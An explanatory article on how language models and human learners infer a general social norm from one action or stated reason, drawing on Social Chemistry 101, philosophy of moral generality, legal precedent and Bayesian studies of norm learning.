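# How language models infer a general social norm from a single action or the reason given for it

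## The task: from one action to a general norm

A social norm is a shared rule about which conduct is acceptable, expected or wrong, which a group backs with approval or disapproval. Norms govern matters as small as running a blender at five in the morning and as serious as reporting a crime. Many are unwritten, and people often learn them from particular cases. Someone does something, someone else objects or explains, and an onlooker infers a rule that applies well beyond that case. Since about 2020, researchers have given a similar task to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads a description of one action, sometimes with a reason for or against it, and writes the general rule that the case illustrates. Because many rules fit any one action, the model can easily write one that is too broad, too narrow or based on the wrong feature of the case.

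### What counts as a norm

A social norm requires more than regular behaviour or private opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives tooth brushing as an example of mere regularity, because most people do it every morning and would do so whether or not they expected others to. A private conviction that something ought to be done is not enough either, because the group may not share it. The entry reports two attempts to define what the group adds. For the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a norm because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too, and may punish them if they don't. For Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of the members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this.

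Both definitions locate the norm in what people expect of one another, which an onlooker cannot see directly. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. They avoided situations where the norm of sharing applied because it was still in force. An observer who went by behaviour alone might have inferred the opposite norm.

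In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). They noted that the two are easy to confuse because people typically do what others approve of. In their first experiment, they either cleaned or littered the floor of a hospital parking garage, tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. On the littered floor, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. The general disapproval of littering was the same in both cases, but a learner who saw only the littered floor could reasonably conclude that littering was fine.

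In this task, the model must state an injunctive norm, which is a norm about what people approve of, and its only evidence may be a record of what one person did. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner. Because the model's output is a sentence, the task can only cover explicit norms.

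### Norm generation and its neighbours

Norm generation is the task of writing a norm in words, given an action. In symbols, a model G takes an action a and possibly some context c, and returns a sentence n that states a norm:

G(a, c) → n

The context may be empty, or it may include the situation in which the person acted, her intention, the consequences, or a rationale, which is a stated explanation of why this particular action is right or wrong. A model that has a rationale still has to generalise from it, because a norm covers every case of the same kind.

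Suppose a woman stays silent about a crime she witnessed. In *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar case through their system, ClarityEthic, which writes a rationale and then a norm for each side. The rationale against her was that silence may prolong a cycle of violence and leave the perpetrator free to continue, and the norm was "It is good to speak up against crimes." The rationale in her favour was that she avoids harm or distress to herself and keeps to the rule against informing on people, and the norm was "It is bad to be a snitch." Most readers will partly agree with both norms but want to qualify them, and the action alone does not settle which crimes people should report or how much danger excuses silence.

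Two other tasks resemble this one but are distinct. The first is judging an action, which Sun and colleagues call valence prediction. The model outputs support or opposition, but no norm. A system can do this well without getting any norm right. On *Moral Stories*, a collection of short narratives built around norms, their scorer matched the human labels 83.8% of the time when given only the action, and 82.7% when also given the norms that ClarityEthic had generated. Adding the norms did not improve the scorer's judgments, so accurate judgments are weak evidence that a model has identified the norm.

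The other neighbouring task is applying a norm that somebody has already supplied. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates generating norms from applying them by using a different model for each. A norm generator reads the user's input and writes the relevant norms. A responder, whose parameters stay fixed, reads those norms with the original input and writes the answer. In their example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the responder, when given norms, adds advice about culturally appropriate clothing. To test the generator on general social and moral norms, Zhang and colleagues gave it the actions and context from 1,000 *Moral Stories* narratives and compared its norms with those in the dataset.

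### Scope and level of generality

The scope of a norm is the set of people, acts and situations to which it applies. (Leibo and colleagues use "scope" more narrowly, for the size of the group that shares a convention, from a single family to a large population of strangers.) A norm's level of generality is how wide its scope is compared with other norms that fit the same action. One norm is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. The silent witness, for example, may have broken both "It is wrong to stay silent about a crime" and the less general "It is wrong to stay silent about a violent crime when speaking up is safe."

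Generality in this sense is easy to confuse with universality. Van der Steen and Musschenga (1992), in *The issue of generality in ethics*, illustrate the difference with two principles from the philosopher R. M. Hare. One forbids killing people, and the other forbids it except in self-defence, in cases of adultery, or in judicial execution. Neither singles out a particular person, time or place, so the two are equally universal, but the first is more general. Van der Steen and Musschenga add that a short rule with no exceptions tends to fail in some cases, while a rule that lists its exceptions holds more reliably but is less general. They argue that the choice between them depends on the context.

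A generated norm is therefore too broad or too narrow only in comparison with the norm people actually hold, and a single action gives just part of the evidence for what that norm covers.

A system that acts on a norm will apply it to cases nobody considered when writing it. If the norm is too broad, the system will object to harmless conduct, and if it is too narrow, the system will let violations pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, an overly broad norm from the generator can influence the responder's answer, and that the responder receives no calibrated estimate of how much to trust the norm.

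### Social Chemistry 101

To train a model to write norms, researchers first had to choose a format for them. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) chose the rule of thumb, one short sentence that joins a judgement to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." They call these rules descriptive because they aimed to record the judgements people hold, not to lay down what is right. This can mislead readers who know Cialdini's terms, in which the rules are injunctive because they state what people approve and disapprove of.

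Social Chemistry 101 starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts in a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 come from another forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, 30,000 come from a corpus of everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of how to behave. Each rule had to make sense without the situation that inspired it. The workers produced 292,000 rules, 260,000 of them unique, with an average length of ten words.

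Even a simple example requires choosing how broad the norm should be. For the situation "Punching someone," Forbes and colleagues give the rule "It is unacceptable to injure a person." The rule replaces punching with injuring, so it also covers kicking, tripping and many other acts. The situation doesn't require this broader rule, though few people would object to it.

Workers then broke the rules down along 12 dimensions. They separated the action from the judgement and marked, among other things, how good or bad the action was, how many people would probably agree, how strong the cultural pressure was, whether the action was legal, and which person in the situation the rule addressed. They produced 365,000 breakdowns and more than 4.5 million annotations. None of the labels records how broadly a rule applies. The closest was an option to set a rule aside as confusing, vague or low quality,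 which workers used for 2% of the rules.

Forbes and colleagues therefore relied on the writing instructions to control how broad the rules were. They asked workers to balance vagueness against specificity, giving "It is rude be selfish" [sic] as a suitably general rule and "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" as one that was too specific. The fuller guidelines add a case in which the narrator did not tip a cashier last Tuesday. A rule that mentions last Tuesday is too specific, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and the approved rule is "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores."

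These examples are hard to reconcile. Calling selfishness rude is about as vague as calling cheapness rude, yet the first is a model to follow and the second is a mistake. The most likely explanation is the reason given in the guidelines, that a very vague rule can be so distantly linked to its situation that it misleads. The cashier case supports this. The customer is in the wrong under the vague rule but not under the approved one, so the choice of breadth changed the verdict as well as how widely the rule applies. Forbes and colleagues concede that this requirement can be the hardest to assess because it is subjective.

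The subjective sense of balance in the data comes from a fairly small group. After a paid qualification round with a quiz and a manual review of sample rules, 137 workers took part. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. Forbes and colleagues therefore limit their study to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. The written rules do not include this limit. The rule about tipping cashiers, for example, specifies the kind of shop but not the country, so the text does not show which people it applies to. When 50 workers labelled each of 400 rules, women and people in more urban areas tended to expect slightly wider agreement with the rules than other workers did.

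Forbes and colleagues trained several language models, including GPT-2 and T5, on such data to predict a rule of thumb from a situation. Training raises the probability p(n | s) that the model assigns to the worker's rule n given the situation s, one word or piece of a word at a time. The model learns how broad the workers tended to make their rules, along with their vocabulary and opinions. If they usually generalized from the particular act to a broad trait such as selfishness, the model will tend to do the same, even where a narrower rule would be right. The training objective does not include a test of whether the rule holds in other cases.

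The human ratings do little to show whether a rule is too broad. Raters scored the relevance of each rule from 1 to 3 on situations that the models had not seen in training. Rules from T5 averaged 2.78 when the model could also choose the accompanying labels, while rules drawn at random from the dataset averaged 1.25. T5 had clearly learned to write rules that bear on the given situation. But the relevance score measures only whether a rule applies to that situation, and an overly broad rule applies as well as a better one. For example, "It's rude to be cheap" could earn a high score for the customer who left no tip.

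## Why one action fits many norms

Suppose Ana refuses to give her younger brother any of her mac'n'cheese, and their parents disapprove. She has broken both of the rules that Forbes and colleagues contrasted for their crowd workers, the narrow "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" and the broad "It is rude to be selfish." She has also broken several rules in between, and her refusal alone does not show which of these rules her family holds.

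### A ladder of norms

The table puts two more norms between the pair from Social Chemistry 101. Each norm is broader than the one above it.

| Norm | An act that it condemns and the norms above it do not |
|---|---|
| It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother. | Ana's refusal |
| It is rude not to share your food with your family. | Refusing your mother a spoonful of soup |
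| It is rude not to share your things with other people. | Refusing to lend a classmate a pencil |
| It is rude to be selfish. | Talking about yourself all evening |

If S(n) is the set of acts that norm n condemns, and a is Ana's refusal, then

a ∈ S(mac'n'cheese) ⊂ S(family food) ⊂ S(sharing) ⊂ S(selfishness)

A learner who sees the parents disapprove of a knows that the true norm condemns a, but all four norms condemn it. Watching Ana refuse ten more times would not help. Evidence from the right-hand column would, such as whether anyone minds when a pupil keeps her pencils to herself. Without such evidence, the learner has to choose on some other basis, such as a prior estimate of how common each norm is.

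The step from sharing to selfishness is less secure than the others because it assumes that every refusal to share is selfish. A girl who keeps her walnut cake away from a classmate with a nut allergy breaks the sharing rule as written, but few people would call her selfish. The sets nest only if we ignore such cases. "Selfish" is also harder to apply than "did not share" because it involves a judgement about Ana's motives. Two people can accept the rule about selfishness and still disagree about whether Ana broke it, so a model that writes this rule leaves much of the judgement to whoever applies it.

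A learner must also decide which feature of the act mattered. When Ana refused to share food with her small brother, her parents may have objected because of the norm "It is rude not to share food," "It is wrong to be unkind to a younger brother or sister" or "It is rude to turn down a reasonable request." These norms are about equally broad, and none contains another. For example, someone can break only the norm about siblings by teasing his little sister, or only the norm about requests by refusing to give a colleague directions.

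Narrowing a norm does not help if the norm is based on the wrong feature. If the parents care about kindness to small children, the norm "It is rude not to share food with relatives at dinner" still doesn't rule out the teasing, and by that norm a man is still rude if he doesn't share his steak with a well-fed uncle.

If a norm can leave out each of the three features or state it at any of four levels, there are 5³ − 1 = 124 norms that mention at least one feature. Many would be odd, but all would fit what Ana did.

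Norms that fit the same action can apply to different people. For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me," Forbes and colleagues list four norms: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The norms about injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and those about theft and betrayal apply to the friend. A model that wrote any of the four would have written a relevant norm.

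### Which description of the act counts

The same difficulty arises in philosophical debates about Immanuel Kant, who proposed testing a maxim, the principle on which a person acts, by asking whether it could serve as a universal law. Anscombe (1958) objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that the test is useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description of the act. She wrote that Kant condemned lying so strictly that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but a lie, for example as a lie in particular circumstances. The choice of description also matters for Ana, because her refusal may fit both "I will never share food," which is hard to want as a law for everyone, and "I will eat my own dinner when I am hungry," which is easy to want.

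Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who held that an act falling under only one principle of utility should be judged by that principle. She thought that almost any act that falls under one such principle falls under several, depending on how you describe it.

Anscombe's example of a grocer shows how descriptions build on one another. A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. In normal circumstances, these facts mean that the customer owes the grocer money. If the customer dodges the debt, he is a bilker, and bilking is a kind of dishonesty or injustice. Anscombe calls the plainer facts "brute" relative to the description they support. She argues that no list of the abnormal circumstances in which they fail to support it could be complete, because one can always imagine another that changes the case. Inferring "acted unjustly" from "did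 not pay for the potatoes" therefore takes a good deal of knowledge about buying and selling, just as inferring "was selfish" from "did not share" takes knowledge about families and meals.

Kantians can reply that a maxim is the agent's own resolution, so the person applying the test cannot simply pick a convenient description. If Ana refused because she wanted to see her brother cry, then a maxim about eating when hungry is not hers, even if it would pass the test. This answers much of Anscombe's objection when the task is to judge Ana, but it helps less when the task is to infer a social norm. The norm belongs to her group, and she can break it without having it in mind. An onlooker also may not know why she refused, and a language model has that information only if the input includes it.

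### Universal principles can be narrow

Requiring a rule to be universal does not push the learner towards a more general norm, because a rule can be universal, in the sense of singling out no particular person, and still be narrow, like the second of R. M. Hare's two principles about killing. *Chapter 6, John Hare's Moral Gap*, on the website Moral Apologetics, summarises the work of a different philosopher, John Hare. It goes further, stating that a maxim can be universal and still mention everything that sets one situation apart from all others, as long as it does so in universal terms.

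"Ana must share her mac'n'cheese with her brother Leo" fails the test of universality because it names two people. The mac'n'cheese rule passes because it applies to anyone who has the dish and a younger brother, and the three broader norms pass too. The test removes names and dates from a norm but doesn't determine how general the norm should be.

In *Freedom and reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argues that universalizability is a thesis about the logic of moral judgements and that nothing substantially moral follows from it. A parent who condemns Ana's refusal must, to be consistent, condemn any other refusal that is the same in the relevant respects, but consistency does not determine whether a refusal to lend a pencil is the same in those respects.

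The purpose of a rule offers more guidance. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) recommended general principles for teaching and for forming good character, and found more specific ones useful for particular cases. By that standard, the Social Chemistry workers had a reason to write broad rules, because they were told to write as if teaching a five-year-old. A mediator in a family quarrel would want a more specific rule. But knowing which rule is most useful doesn't establish which norm a group already holds. "It is rude to be selfish" may be the best thing to teach Ana even if her parents were enforcing a narrower rule about meals.

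Particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, doubt that exceptionless moral principles exist at any level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents this argument against them. A wrong act is wrong because of its non-moral features, and good judges can detect those features and work out from them whether the act is wrong. Unless this ability is inexplicable, it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect the features to the verdict, and moral principles state such regularities.

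Particularists reply that a feature can count differently in different cases. A brother's hunger is normally a reason to share dinner with him, but not if he has to fast before an operation the next morning. Defenders of principles can add an exception for operations to the rule, but then they must explain why the list of exceptions would ever end.

Particularists deny that moral truth takes the form of exceptionless rules, but they can accept that families hold and enforce rules about sharing food. A model that generates such a rule can describe the family correctly even if following the rule is sometimes wrong, so this dispute is less of a problem for norm generation than it may appear. Particularism does give a reason to expect that a ten-word norm will fail somewhere, and that the people who hold it will recognise exceptions they have never listed.

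### What rule does a decided case stand for?

Courts in common-law systems such as England's routinely have to solve this problem, because a court decides one dispute and later courts must work out what rule the decision established. Lawyers call the binding part of a decision its *ratio decidendi*. In his lecture *Precedent in English Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Leggatt (2024) quotes the standard textbook, which defines the ratio as any ruling on a point of law that the judge treats, openly or by implication, as a necessary step towards the conclusion.

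Even with a definition, the ratio is hard to state. Leggatt emphasises that a common-law rule, unlike a statute, has no definitive wording. In the nineteenth-century case Rylands v Fletcher, water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the courts found the defendant strictly liable. Lawyers have argued ever since about which activities the rule covers, whether the use of the land must be abnormal, and whether the claimant has to be a neighbouring landowner.

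The jurist Arthur Goodhart proposed looking for the ratio in the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. Lücke (1989) discusses this in *Ratio Decidendi* as Goodhart's "material facts" theory. It can be difficult to find out which facts the judge considered material. If the court gave no opinion, Goodhart would count every fact on the record except the plainly immaterial ones, which produces a much narrower rule. In the case of Ana's parents, the method would discard the colour of the bowl. If they had only frowned, it would keep the pasta, the brother and his hunger, and the resulting rule would be close to the bottom of the ladder.

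The legal theorist Julius Stone pointed out that even a complete list of material facts leaves a choice, because each fact can be stated at many levels of generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with a case about a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The ginger beer could be classed as a beverage or, more broadly, as something people consume, a product made for people to use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. If the next claimant has a rash from a badly made shirt, a rule about beverages would not cover her, but a rule about products made for people to use may win her the case. According to the entry, the court's reasoning will usually support one level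 over another, though in some cases the level remains unclear.

Later judges can also move a precedent down the ladder by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a difference between the cases and making a narrower ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits. The new ruling must keep the factors in the old ratio, and it must still support the result in the old case.

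These limits control how a court narrows a rule but not how far. Leggatt's extreme example is Lord Denning, who disagreed with an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop. In the legal equivalent of the mac'n'cheese rule, Denning called it a decision on "the particular facts of the paint shop and nothing else," binding only if another such paint shop turned up.

### What a stated reason adds

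Leggatt borrows two labels from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin for how lawyers read a precedent. Lawyers who treat it as an edict give priority to what the judge said, while those who treat it as an example give priority to what the judge did. Legal theorists draw a related but more exact contrast between the result model and the reason model. On the result model, an earlier decision binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. On the reason model, the court's stated reason also matters because it shows how the court ranked the competing considerations, and later courts must respect that ranking.

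Three considerations count against Ana's refusal to share her meal with her brother: he was hungry, she had more than she could eat, and he was a small child in her care. The one consideration in her favour is that she cooked the meal herself. Her parents decide that she was wrong.

Let W be the set of considerations against her and E the set in her favour, with W′ and E′ for the same two sets in some later case. If the parents give only their verdict, it settles the later case when

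W ⊆ W′ and E′ ⊆ E

In words, everything that counted against Ana is present again, and there is no new excuse. If the parents also give a reason r, which is some part of W, the ruling settles the later case when

r ⊆ W′ and E′ ⊆ E

This condition is easier to meet because r is only a part of W. A stated reason can therefore extend a ruling to cases that the bare verdict would leave open, because it shows which features the parents did not need to reach their verdict. The table compares the bare verdict with two reasons the parents might have given. A missing consideration does not count as an excuse in either model.

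| Later refusal | Verdict alone | "He was hungry, and you had plenty" | "He is little, and you were looking after him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana made more sandwiches than she can eat and refuses one to a hungry cousin of her own age | Open | Wrong | Open |
| Ana cooked more than she can eat and refuses a taste to her brother, who is in her care but not hungry | Open | Open | Wrong |
| The original case again, except that her brother is allergic to milk | Open | Open | Open |

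Both reasons support the same verdict on the original refusal but commit the parents to different verdicts in later cases. This makes the parents' own reason valuable to a learner, provided that a language model didn't supply it for them. The reason may also commit them to more than they meant. Parents who mentioned the little brother might be surprised that their reason requires Ana to give him a taste whenever he wants one, if her only excuse for refusing is that she did the cooking. They could still narrow the rule afterwards, as a court does when it distinguishes a precedent.

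The allergy is a new consideration in Ana's favour, so neither reason settles that case, although most parents would now want her to refuse. The wording of a reason can also leave its scope unclear, since "You had plenty" may mean plenty of food or plenty of anything. The ruling doesn't apply to Ana's crayons if it means food, but if it means anything, she has to share those too when another child needs them, and the parents' rule is near the top of the ladder. Neither model provides a way to choose between these readings, because both start from a list of considerations that somebody has already worded at a particular level of generality.

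## How a learner can choose among candidate norms

Ana's refusal to share fits every norm on the ladder of generality, but a learner can still consider some of those norms more probable than others. In Bayesian inference, the learner gives each candidate a prior probability, works out how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were the true norm, and multiplies the two. The learner then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the posterior probabilities, which are its updated beliefs.

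### The size principle

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, borrow an example about dice. Someone rolls a hidden die, which has either four sides or ten, eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. Both dice could produce this sequence, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a 7 or a 9 by now. Each of these rolls has a probability of 1/4 with four sides and 1/10 with ten, so the sequence is (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely with four sides.

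A norm resembles a die with one face for each kind of act it condemns. Suppose Ana's parents hold norm h, and the violations they point out are a random sample of the acts that h condemns. If h condemns |h| kinds of act, each kind comes up with probability 1/|h|. After a set D of n violations, all of which h condemns,

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

If a candidate norm h fails to condemn even one of the example actions, its posterior probability is zero. Among the norms that fit the evidence, smaller ones, which condemn fewer actions, become more probable relative to larger ones with every new example. This is called the size principle.

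In a hypothetical example, a learner considers three nested norms, about sharing food with a younger brother, sharing food with family, and sharing things with anyone. They cover 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of act. The learner expects families to hold broad norms, so the priors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After one rebuke that all three norms would explain, the learner divides each prior by the number of kinds of act the norm covers, which gives 0.1/10 = 0.01, 0.3/100 = 0.003 and 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006. Dividing these by their total, 0.0136, gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. The narrowest norm is now the most probable, although the broadest was six times as probable before the rebuke.

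| Evidence | Narrow norm (10) | Middle norm (100) | Broad norm (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One rebuke that fits all three norms | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Three such rebukes | 0.997 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| Those three, and one for refusing her mother soup | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Three rebukes, but not sampled from the norm | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Those three and the soup, not sampled from the norm | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

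The last two rows drop the assumption about sampling. Suppose a visitor asks the parents about three occasions when Ana kept food from her brother, and they say each time that she was wrong. The visitor chose the topic, so the learner can't infer anything from the fact that nobody mentioned pencils. Every norm under which the three refusals are wrong predicts the parents' answers equally well. The size term disappears, and the posterior equals the prior whether the learner hears three such answers or thirty.

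Norm generation is usually closer to the visitor's case. Forbes and colleagues collected their situations before anyone wrote a rule of thumb, so they did not draw the situations at random from the acts that a particular norm condemns, although people who ask a forum whether they behaved badly have probably chosen a case where some norm applies. One such situation therefore gives a model little evidence for the narrowest norm that fits over a broader one. The model has to rely on its prior, which comes largely from the norms in its training data.

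With or without random sampling, the rebuke about soup rules out the narrow norm only if a single norm explains all the rebukes. The parents might instead have one norm about little brothers and another about mothers.

The size of a norm is also less definite than the number of faces on a die, because it depends on how acts are divided. Refusing to lend a pencil, a pen or a ruler could count as one kind of act or as three. Dividing acts more finely at the broad end of the ladder makes the broad norm larger and so less probable, although the family's norm hasn't changed. The learner therefore still faces Anscombe's problem of choosing the relevant description when deciding how to count acts.

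### Expectations from earlier rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why people read moral rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. The everyday rule about litter condemns only dropping your own wrapper, whereas a utilitarian rule, which would aim to minimise litter, would also condemn walking past someone else's. Nichols and colleagues argued that children could learn such distinctions from scant and ambiguous evidence, though philosophers had attributed them to emotion or an innate moral grammar. Acts that produce an outcome are a subset of the acts that produce or allow it, so a child who hears only about people who dropped litter should favour the narrower, act-based rule.

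*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments needed only one sample violation, an agent intentionally causing an outcome, to infer that the rule prohibited causing that outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone would not make a learner so confident. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it, a rule against both covers twice as many cases as a rule against causing it alone. For a learner with equal priors, one example then raises the probability of the narrower rule only from 1/2 to 2/3, so participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start.

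That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols proposed that people form it by generalizing from the rules they already know, which makes it an overhypothesis, or a belief about what rules are generally like. They tested this in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules, which prohibited only causing an outcome, or three consequence-based rules, which also prohibited allowing it. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, which used laws, participants who saw examples of strict liability, under which even an accident counts as a violation, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

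These results show that experience can shift the expectation, though it may still have an innate starting point. They also suggest that a prior can be quite specific to a setting. The participants had presumably lived among act-based rules all their lives, yet three rules in a study were enough to influence how they read the next one. They may have treated the study's rules as a separate group, expecting them to resemble one another more than they resembled rules outside the study.

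Learners also draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned only prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one of each tended to assume that an untaught action was allowed, but less so if it might cause harm.

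In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) objected to several parts of the fuller theory in Nichols's 2021 book. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. May thinks children learn about white lies partly through reinforcement, by noticing that nobody punishes these lies and that being told one hurts little, and partly by deliberating. He also noted that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain wide rules as fully as narrow ones. Adults also sometimes revise a norm by reasoning about consistency. In May's example, Americans who loved a gay friend or relative came to see that they could not consistently reject other gay people.

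Nichols's theory contains part of a reply. By May's own account, Nichols claims only that reinforcement cannot explain moral judgement without some mental representation of rules, and accepts that people should infer a wide rule when they have evidence for one. A child whose parents scold him for forgetting his grandmother's birthday has evidence for a wide rule.

May also objected that what parents treat as a violation is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. This matters less when the aim is to learn which norm a group holds, since the parents' reactions are then the right evidence. His point about exceptions is harder to answer, because a white lie that nobody minds is informative, but the formula above takes only violations as input.

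### How widely people generalise

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested whether three-year-olds would see a norm where an adult had given no sign of one. In each of two experiments, 48 children watched an adult take objects out of a bag, laugh in surprise and do something pointless with them, such as pulling a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. A puppet then used the same objects to get the same result in a different way. Each child had four trials, and the researchers counted those in which the child protested, which included correcting the puppet, showing it the adult's way or telling on it.

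A third of the children saw the adult demonstrate the action for them, a third happened to see a stranger do it on purpose, and a third saw the stranger do it by accident. In the first experiment, the three groups protested on an average of 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38 trials respectively. In the second experiment, Schmidt and colleagues removed any remaining hint that the objects had a proper use by having the adult find junk on the child's chair, put it in a trash bag and later pull some of it out to play with. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but children still protested significantly more after intentional actions than after accidents.

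One stranger playing with rubbish is very weak evidence of a norm, so these children must already have had a strong expectation that there would be one. Accidents rarely triggered this expectation. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that children see a norm in every intentional act, and they tested only arbitrary actions with no obvious purpose. Protest was infrequent, perhaps because some children were shy, and the protest score included plain instructions to the puppet as well as statements about right and wrong. The children who did protest applied the norm to a newcomer, so they took it to apply broadly across people. The experiments did not test whether they would extend it to other objects.

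In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) directly measured which people learners think a rule covers, and compared the results with the size principle. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were described as breaking a rule. Participants decided whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the size of the group the four violators came from. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four to come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, but not from one that makes up 80%. They later ran the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children aged five to eight.

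The table shows how often participants extended the rule beyond the group in the video, and how often a Bayesian learner with equal priors would do so. In the last row, the whole island belonged to one group.

| Group's share of the island | Bayesian learner with equal priors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | – |

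Adults responded to group size in the predicted direction, but in every condition they inferred wider norms than the unbiased learner. The younger children inferred even wider norms. In the 20% condition, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 66% of their judgements, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds.

Partington and colleagues note that some bias of this kind is necessary. If every logically possible norm has the same prior, the size principle always favours the one that covers only the observed cases, and the learner never generalises. That norm would forbid Ana only to refuse this bowl of mac'n'cheese to this brother on this evening. A learner needs a prior against such norms to infer even the least general norm on the ladder.

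A fixed preference for wide norms doesn't fully explain the adults' answers, though. Suppose the share of adults who extended the rule reflects how strongly a typical adult believed it applied to everyone. The prior odds in favour of the wide norm would then have to be about 240 to 1 to produce 28% in the 20% condition, but only about 2 to 1 to produce 48% in the 80% condition. Adults therefore seem to have used group size more weakly than the formula requires. Some may have guessed, and others may not have regarded the four islanders in the video as a random sample of rule-breakers.

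Children also generalise from some kinds of conduct to others. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood. Half saw residents binning their litter, returning dropped money and cleaning up after a dog, and half saw residents behaving badly in the same situations. The children then estimated how many people there would do each of five things, three of which the slideshow had not covered: recycling, helping an elderly neighbour with groceries and keeping a misdelivered package. The two groups' estimates differed sharply even on those three.

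The children who had seen bad behaviour also shared less themselves. Given 13 quarters to divide with an anonymous child from the neighbourhood, they gave a median of five, and the other children gave a median of six. The slideshow did not mention sharing money. The difference did not appear in a later task in which the children could help the experimenters, so they seem to have inferred something broad about conduct that applied only in one place.

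A broad inference is reasonable here even under the size principle, because the slideshow showed eleven different situations, and a norm about litter could not explain the dog or the dropped money. However, Schroeder and colleagues asked about descriptive norms, and a child might expect the residents to litter and still think they disapprove of littering.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people and language models on a simpler task, the number game. A player sees up to four numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges whether other numbers up to 100 belong to the same concept. People generalised from a single number, some to nearby numbers and others to a rule such as multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Of the simplified Bayesian models they tried, the one that fitted o1-mini best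 had no prior and picked the concept that made the examples most likely, which for a single example is the smallest concept available.

For people, the results were almost the reverse. Removing the prior gave the worst fit, while removing the size term hardly mattered. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the model without the size term scored 0.33, and the full model scored 0.36 with its standard settings and 0.30 after fitting. Adults in the island study also used size less than the principle predicts. The result for o1-mini is weaker evidence about norms, because models have improved greatly since then and a number concept involves no approval or disapproval, but it shows how a learner without a useful prior can fail to generalise at all.

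### A program that infers norms from behaviour

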